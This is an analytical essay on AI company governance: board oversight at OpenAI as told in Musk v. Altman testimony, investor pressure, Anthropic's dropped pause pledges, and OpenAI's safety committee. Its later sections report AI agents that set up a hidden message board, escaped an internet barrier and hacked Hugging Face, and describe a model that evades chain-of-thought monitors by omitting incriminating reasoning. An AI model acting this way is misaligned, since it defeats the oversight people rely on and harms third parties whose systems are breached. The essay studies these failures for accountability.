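Only the India deployment clearly meets the definition of a bypassed review. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, a review was nearly bypassed, and the dispute over the enhancements was about what the directors heard.

It is unclear how much protection a review offered in those years. In her video deposition, Toner said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the safety board's early tests were slapdash, skipping one may have reduced safety only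 slightly at the time. The company would still have lost a chance to improve the tests and a record of what it knew before release.

### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help directors oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) summarizes her testimony as a claim that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments.

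Toner had told the same story on a podcast in May 2024, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported at the time. That was about ten weeks before Musk filed the suit that came to trial, so she did not shape the story to fit it. She also said on the podcast that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Mezha's *The OpenAI board learned about the launch of ChatGPT* (2024). She was not under oath then, and this broader accusation is harder to check than the one about Twitter.

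Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, told the jury that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. On this evidence, the directors were troubled because nobody had told them about the launch, not because they thought the chatbot was too dangerous to release.

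Zilis is the least independent of these witnesses. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She was a co-plaintiff in the suit until she dropped out before the trial, and Musk's lawyers represented her when she testified. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. When she said she now recalled messages she had previously not remembered, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. The account of the board's reaction would be shaky if it rested on her word alone. But Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, also said that Altman had not told the board about the launch, so the lack of notice is about as well established as anything in the trial.

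How serious the omission was depends partly on what executives expected. According to Mezha, the launch was fairly quiet, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT simply as a model that interacts by conversation. If Altman thought he was releasing a minor product, he may not have seen a reason to alert the directors, which would make the omission look more careless than secretive. That is still a poor defense of the system, because it leaves the board dependent on the chief executive to recognize which launches are important. This one turned out to be one of the most consequential in the company's history.

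### What the directors could rely on

McCauley joined the board in 2018 and resigned in November 2023, when Altman returned days after the board had dismissed him. In her video deposition, she said the nonprofit board's job was to oversee the business beneath it. She said directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them and weren't confident that the information they received allowed "decisions in an informed way". Piedmont Exedra reports that her "buckets of concerns" included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders.

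One of her examples concerned Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley intended to remove Toner. If so, directors could not rely on the chief executive even to report one another's opinions accurately, and needed to check with each other directly.

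McCauley and Toner both lost their board seats in the struggle over Altman's firing, so they have a reason to present the firing as justified. Their testimony still fits the theory that a board that depends on managers for information will learn of problems by other routes. Toner learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and the independent directors received screenshots about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in a memo that bypassed the chief executive. The testimony is a weak test of the theory, though, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask about the times when Altman briefed his directors properly.

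### The evidence in OpenAI's favor

Murati gave the most damaging testimony about the DSB, but she said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and did not present herself as a safety whistleblower. She described the disputed review as one example of how he made her job harder. Khaleej Times quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023.

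Mira Murati also wanted Altman to stay. She told the court that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the board dismissed him, and that the directors had not followed a process that people could trust. Her support for him makes it harder to discount her as an enemy, although she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Verge (2026) put her at the center of its account of the dismissal. She supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then supported his return.

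Her distinction between management and safety has some merit. A chief executive who tells people what they want to hear will also cause trouble over budgets and promotions, and confusion about a review does not prove indifference to danger. But when two executives disagree about whether a model needs a safety review, the management problem is also a safety problem, although it did no harm in this case because Murati checked.

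Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her answer was awkward for Musk, who owned xAI while asking the court to punish OpenAI for neglecting safety. But it has little bearing on whether OpenAI followed its own rules, since a company can be more careful than a competitor and still release a model before review.

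Other witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that OpenAI's "chief futurist" testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting when he questioned Musk's commitment to AI safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified about releases that OpenAI had delayed. After Altman's first day on the stand, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* judged that neither side had offered a reassuring story about AI governance. That seems right, and it is unsurprising when each side chooses witnesses to discredit the other.

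### Where ordinary staff come in

The people whom Altman allegedly misled or left uninformed were mostly directors and senior executives. ChatGPT reversed the usual pattern of exclusion, since the employees who built and launched it must have known about it, while the directors did not. A way for staff to brief directors might have fixed that, but a formal right for staff to be consulted would not have.

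Campbell came closest to speaking for ordinary employees. She saw OpenAI turn from a research organization, where people often discussed AGI and safety, into one focused on products. In 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team. Around the same time, it closed its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Members of her team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell didn't see one that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety than their predecessors.

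Closing a team that studies a company's largest risks removes people who might have warned of them, even though companies are entitled to reorganize and employees in any business often learn of a reorganization only once it is settled. Campbell thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Her testimony gives one employee's view of one team, and Musk's lawyers called her, so it cannot show how most of OpenAI's staff saw the change.

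Murati's rank also mattered. When Altman told her the lawyers had cleared a model, she could go straight to Kwon, compare the two accounts and insist on a review. A much more junior tester would probably have heard only that the legal department had approved an exemption, and had little standing to question it. The simplest protection would be to require any exemption in writing, with a lawyer's name on it, and to send a copy to the people due to carry out the review.

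McCauley told the court that the failures of OpenAI's internal governance were a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI, because leaving decisions about it to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake. The events she described took place in 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee.

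## What investment terms show about investor pressure

The OpenAI directors who had lost trust in Sam Altman dismissed him in November 2023, then agreed within five days to take him back. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it could cause OpenAI severe financial harm if the dismissal stood. Investors in other AI companies have similar power over other decisions.

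### Influence without a vote

Investors who have no vote on a decision can still change what it costs the people who make it.

| Lever | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional money | The investor pays later instalments only if the company meets a condition | SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI |
| Rights to withdraw or convert | The investor can reclaim its money, or turn it into debt, if the company breaks a term | OpenAI's October 2024 funding round |
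| Computing power | The investor also rents out the data centers that the company needs | Microsoft at OpenAI; Amazon and Google at Anthropic |
| Job offers | The investor offers to hire the company's staff | Microsoft in November 2023 |
| Tender offers | Employees can turn their shares into cash only if the investors go ahead | OpenAI's planned share sale in late 2023 |
| A stock-market listing | Everyone who owns shares has a reason to avoid bad news before it | Anthropic in 2026 |

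An investment condition can affect safety without mentioning it. Suppose an investor will pay $5 billion if a product reaches a sales target by June. Delaying the release until July for more tests would put that money at risk, even if the investor has no opinion about the tests. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the share-trading firm Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones. These terms give Amazon leverage, but they aren't evidence that Amazon has used it.

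Investor pressure is hard to recognize when it operates through employees, as it does with job offers and tender offers. A researcher who signs a petition may be expressing an opinion, protecting a share sale, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the signature.

### Altman's removal and return

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that ran its business. Microsoft owned 49 percent of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, a summary of a paper by two Harvard legal scholars. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to use its technology.

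1. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff had no warning, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.
2. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
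3. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.
4. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

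According to Altiorem, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 91 percent, signed. Employees kept adding their names during Monday, so some counts from the time are lower and others slightly higher.

Many of those employees were also waiting to sell shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that, according to press reports, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Investors would have been very unlikely to pay that price for a company that had lost its chief executive and most of its researchers, so employees hoping to sell had a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

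### Worker voice or investor pressure?

Published accounts disagree about who won the dispute over Altman's firing. A Fortune (2026) essay published during the Musk trial described it as a contest between the board's charter and capital, and concluded, "The capital won." The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits both Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force". The second account seems closer to the truth, because Microsoft had no power to reinstate Altman, and the staff had no obvious way to leave together without Microsoft.

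Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because it would have let them stay together, with plenty of computing power and a license to the technology they already used. Good AI researchers could find work elsewhere in 2023, but if 700 people had taken jobs at twenty companies, they would have broken up the team that made them valuable.

Money is unlikely to explain every signature. Suppose a fifth of the staff, or 154 people, had no shares to sell. Even if all 70 or so employees who didn't sign were in that group, more than half the group would still have signed. These people may have liked Altman, feared for their jobs or resented a board that had explained so little. Mira Murati wanted Altman back despite her complaints about him. The employees also didn't decide independently. Many must have watched their colleagues sign, so the 700 signatures are weaker evidence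 of opinion than 700 secret ballots would have been.

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish the motives of employees and directors. If signing rates rose with the value of an employee's shares, that would suggest the tender offer influenced who signed. A large jump in signatures after Microsoft guaranteed jobs would suggest that many employees had been unwilling to risk signing without that guarantee. Messages among the directors might show whether they feared losing the staff or losing Microsoft's money and computing power. The clearest test would be a dispute between staff and investors. In November 2023 both groups wanted the same thing, so the outcome can't show that employees would have won against investors.

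The letter also falls outside the definition of worker voice. Staff exercised enormous power for a weekend, but they gained no standing, formal way to influence decisions. The signatories wanted a different board and the return of their chief executive, but they didn't ask for a seat on the board or a right to know about later decisions.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the paper that Altiorem summarizes, treats the episode as a warning about directors who can override investors in the name of a mission. The title refers to the ice-cream brand whose independent directors stopped sales through its Israeli licensee in 2021. Unilever, the parent company, overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried argued that OpenAI's directors had likewise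 "achieved the exact opposite of their mission" because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left.

That fairly describes what followed, but it could support opposite remedies. One, which Fried's argument suggests, is to give mission-minded directors less power. Another is to give them their own money and computing power so that an investor can't defeat them so easily. Gioino points out that only three companies have tried such an arrangement, which is too few to show which remedy is better.

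### The price of restructuring OpenAI

OpenAI's funding contracts show investor pressure more clearly than the events of that weekend, because they tied money to a deadline for changing who controlled the company. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December OpenAI said publicly that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure.

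The next funding round increased the pressure. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to receive the full amount. SoftBank disclosed that it could otherwise cut the total to $20 billion. A director who delayed the restructuring three months past the deadline to negotiate better safeguards could therefore have cost the company $20 billion.

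SoftBank had good commercial reasons for the condition. OpenAI's existing structure limited investors' profits and gave control to directors who had no duty to investors, and one such board had nearly destroyed the business in 2023. There is no evidence that SoftBank wanted weaker safety tests. But its terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure quickly, and the people negotiating over OpenAI's safeguards had to work to SoftBank's deadline.

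Sixteen former employees objected through a court filing, an open letter, or both. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to submit a brief. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees were among more than 30 people who signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Five of the nine had also joined the brief.

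The signatories asked the two attorneys general to halt the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI needed approval from both, so either could block a plan that investors badly wanted.

OpenAI replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit, which would grow as the business grew. Its spokesperson also said that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic, which has a similar corporate structure. The organizers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

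On May 5, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The former employees may have helped, but California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had also urged the state to intervene, and Musk was suing OpenAI. The talks with the attorneys general had probably begun before the letter, since the reversal came so soon after it.

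OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after agreeing to 20 concessions. The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* lists the safeguards that the letter's signatories feared losing. Not For Private Gain, which published the letter, has since tracked what happened to those safeguards.

| Safeguard at stake | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Kept, through its power to appoint the directors |
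| The mission comes before profit | Kept for safety and security decisions; directors weigh both on other matters |
| A cap on investors' profits | Gone; the nonprofit has shares worth close to $200 billion instead |
| A majority of independent directors | Required on the PBC's board, which judges its own members' independence |
| A promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first | OpenAI had to adopt the charter containing the promise, but Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the promise still stands |

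The signatories kept some of what they wanted, including the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release, though Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Investors got the profit cap removed. SoftBank went ahead with its investment even though the nonprofit kept control, so OpenAI had originally planned to give up more than it needed to in order to get the money.

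All sixteen objectors had already left OpenAI, which fits the prediction that public critics would mostly be former staff. Their public campaign doesn't show whether current employees objected internally or welcomed the new structure, which was expected to make their shares easier to sell.

A stock-market listing could reopen the settlement. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers. Fried told Gioino that if the structure hurt OpenAI's valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. This is only a forecast, but it fits the pattern of 2025.

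### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, when it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that version said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outpaced the necessary safeguards. A longtime critic of the company reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound when he sailed past the sirens.

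In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers of a later protest cited this decision as evidence against the company. Employees who joined because they thought these commitments were binding had reason to feel misled.

In May, three months after the change, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and on June 1 it confidentially filed for a listing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A promise to stop work could have worried investors buying those shares. But the order of events is weak evidence that investor pressure led to the change, and no investor is known to have asked for it.

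Competition explains the decision at least as well. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with no outside investors might make the same choice if it believed its rivals would not slow down. The two pressures are hard to separate because investors give the most money to companies that look likely to win.

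### What the listing changed

Investors once had more formal power over Anthropic than they have now. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's designers made the majority that stockholders need to override the trustees grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), their article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the override power "a kind of failsafe." Fried thinks the override makes the structure workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not push too far.

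An earlier version of Anthropic's charter also gave investors a say over particular decisions. According to loops, certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, the Trust's four directors would have been only 57 percent, so they could not have approved such a matter alone.

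The founders gained most from the new structure. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, citing two people familiar with the plan, reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the investors holding its non-voting stock are mainly strategic business partners.

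Investors knew these terms when they bought shares, and demand was strong. On November 17 Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale brought in $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion went to Anthropic before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

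If Anthropic's leaders reluctantly weakened the pause commitments under pressure from investors, they can now restore them without fear of losing a shareholder vote. If they don't, competition or their own beliefs will look to outsiders like a better explanation for the change.

The test isn't perfect, because the founders are still exposed to the share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but each would keep shares worth about $4 billion. Employees also own shares, and a falling price would make it harder for the company to hire and keep people. Public investors can therefore put pressure on Anthropic by selling.

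Anthropic's spending plans create another kind of pressure. By November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $121.3 billion of this is due to the cloud business of Google, which is also a large shareholder. The total is about thirteen times Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over two decades, the commitments would come to roughly $45 billion a year, which current revenue would cover. But Anthropic must pay most of this whether or not it releases a new model, so a long pause would be much more expensive than in 2023.

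Anthropic should be able to afford to delay a release by a few months. Mowshowitz calculated before the listing that the company had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised.

The November 2 version of Anthropic's filing added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, because companies list a wide range of dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

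The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself even though it warns that such AI could escape human control. The statement also said Anthropic used its reputation for safety to court "investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

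The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, Lessig, and Nate Soares, who runs an institute focused on the danger of AI escaping control. Others have AI businesses of their own, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Such a varied group probably did not all sign for the same reason. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic's reputation is disputed, but it contains no evidence about what investors asked for.

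### The case for raising so much money

The companies respond that safety work at the frontier needs capital on this scale. Anthropic has long argued that it can't study the dangers of the most capable models without building them, which takes enormous computing power. If a careful company runs out of money, its researchers and customers may go to a less careful one. OpenAI adds that its nonprofit can do more good with a valuable stake in a successful business than with control of a failing one.

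The argument for taking investors' money has some merit. A safety team without access to a frontier model can't find the problems that appear only in such a model. An employee who wants the company to refuse the money should be able to say who would do the work instead. Fried made a similar point about OpenAI when he told Gioino that its structure was "the best that could have been done, given the constraints".

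Competition and the expense of larger models are reasons for an AI company to raise money, but they don't show that it must accept every condition attached to the money. There is always a competitor and a larger model to pay for, so the same argument can justify almost anything. OpenAI received SoftBank's investment without giving up nonprofit control. Investors could also relieve some of the pressure, without giving up much, by agreeing to move back a payment deadline whenever a safety committee delays a release.

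## What governance documents and incidents show about internal safety committees

A safety committee can resist pressure from investors only if it has the power to delay a release, hears about problems in time and is willing to act. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best-documented example. Agreements with two state governments describe its powers, its chair has testified about using them, and a serious incident tested the arrangement about nine months after the agreements.

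### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, weeks after its top safety executive resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team. According to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*, it had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards before reporting to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to review his own company's safety work. At that point the committee could only make recommendations.

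Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that OpenAI also gave the committee authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

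In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. Kolter gained "full observation rights" at meetings of the for-profit company's board and access to the AI safety information it receives. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI had granted them itself and could presumably have withdrawn them, but doing so now would break a commitment to two states.

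On safety and security matters, the agreements also require the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a two-month delay would make a model safer but cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore the shareholders' loss, which directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh against the public's gain.

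The rule is strict as written, but directors can interpret it loosely. A director could sincerely believe that early release serves humanity, or that the mission needs the $1 billion. It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what it counts as a safety or security matter. A Pentagon contract could count as one or be treated as an ordinary sale.

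Seven of the concessions bear directly on oversight of the business.

| Concession | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the PBC's charter; how directors have applied it is not public |
| The SSC has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee has formally requested two delays |
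| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No staff are known to work on oversight |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report had appeared by early September 2026 |
| Leaders of both organizations meet the attorneys general's offices regularly | Nothing about the meetings is public |

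The first annual report was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC used its powers, what resources it has and how it learned of safety incidents.

### Who judges a model

The Safety Advisory Group, which sits below the SSC and is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, does most of the work of judging a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The group's leadership rotates in one-year terms, according to a company spokesperson cited in the newsletter Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

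At OpenAI, the internal experts advise, and executives can overrule them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could then intervene, but only if its members knew about the disagreement. The framework would work better if any rejected recommendation went to the SSC automatically, with the reasons for rejecting it. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) has asked OpenAI whether the company has rejected any of the SSC's own recommendations.

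Models that reach the framework's "High" capability level need safeguards before OpenAI deploys them. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also control the risks while it is developing the model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. *Not For Private Gain* notes, however, that OpenAI faces penalties under California law only for breaking the new document, which promises less. For example, the new document omits the framework's commitment to stop further development of a model at the Critical level, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

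OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models. It also covers some internal use, in cases where a model might get around human oversight. This internal coverage matters because many of OpenAI's worst known failures in 2026 involved models that no customer could use.

### Two delays and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had ended up delaying a model "many other times." He said the committee had met no pushback.

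This is good evidence that the SSC is more than an advisory panel. It would be stronger with the names of the models, the lengths of the delays and the reasons for them. Management may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee, or because they cost the company little money. A dispute over an expensive delay would be better evidence of the committee's power.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections, then judged them good enough for a release. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement.

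OpenAI had evidence for that judgment. In simulated tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra was harder to supervise because it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra-class models could evade those monitors under adversarial conditions.

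A safety committee should examine questions like whether better behavior justified weaker supervision. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions the SSC. The committee may well have reviewed and approved Astra, since it had the power to stop the release and the release went ahead. But there is no public record of its approval, its reasons or any conditions it set.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best test of OpenAI's governance came before Astra's release, when weeks of warning signs preceded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

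- **May 12.** Agents began using an improvised message board inside OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. A team noticed it as early as May but did not understand its significance.
- **May 26.** Agents first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet, according to a September letter to Altman from the congressman Greg Casar (2026).
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
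- **July 4 and 5.** An internal service crashed. The next day OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident, according to a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
- **July 7.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after patching the service. The main events of the attack followed over the next week.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
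- **July 21.** OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it.

Published accounts differ on whether OpenAI paused the evaluations. Casar writes that OpenAI let them continue after both the June 27 and July 5 alerts, while Not For Private Gain describes a restart on July 7, which implies a short break. It is also unclear exactly how OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

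The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* indicates that OpenAI accepts it missed chances to prevent the breach. Some staff knew the problem was not new. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that the breach looked like a big warning shot from outside, but "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

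Nobody has said publicly when the SSC learned of the earlier incidents. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, so its members knew about the breach by early September at the latest. Blumenthal asked Altman to say by September 24 when the company had informed the committee. In August, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress had asked what rules governed when staff must tell leadership about such an incident, and whether staff had followed those rules.

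On-call staff made the decision on June 27, perhaps reasonably given what they could see, and directors may have known nothing about it. On the known facts, then, this wasn't a case of executives ignoring employees. Giving employees more say over releases wouldn't have helped, but a rule requiring staff to report any escape from a test environment to the SSC within a day might have, because somebody with more time and a wider view could have connected the May and June warnings.

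The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, did not cover the model mainly responsible for the incident, because it was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Next Web notes a similar gap in European law, which requires companies to report serious incidents only for models they have put on the market.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. That rating seems too strong. A serious failure shows that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that directors put shareholders' interests ahead of safety. If the directors didn't know about the tests, they didn't weigh those interests against safety.

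### What the outside evaluators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to investigate the agents' behavior. Their 91-page analysis appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. Casar gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13, and says the evaluators had six days of supervised access and could not see all the models' output. The accounts may describe different things, such as the period the evaluators were asked to analyze and the records they could open.

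Either way, the limits affected what anyone could learn about governance. The period from the first messages on May 12 to July 13 lasted 63 days. The shorter review period covers seven of them and leaves out both the June 27 decision and the days before the July 7 restart. The longer one covers 18 days and includes both, but leaves out May, when a team first noticed something odd. Both end before the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened and decided what to tell the public. METR listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, and Casar says the evaluators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

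OpenAI had some good reasons to limit the investigation. The company could reasonably want to protect its trade secrets and stolen credentials, and a narrow investigation could finish quickly. Many of the key events also took place from July 7 to 13. Few companies invite outsiders to investigate a security failure and publish the results within weeks. But an investigation into how agents behaved can't show whether managers acted responsibly, and no outside evaluator is known to have been asked to assess that.

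The September 2026 White House accord on outside evaluators could improve matters. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump on September 29, with companies under new pressure to account for how people could abuse their models. The accord's effect in a case like Hugging Face would depend on who sets the terms. OpenAI admitted evaluators in August, so a promise to admit them would have changed little. The evaluators would have needed the right to choose which dates to examine and to question the staff who made the decisions.

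### The committee's weaknesses

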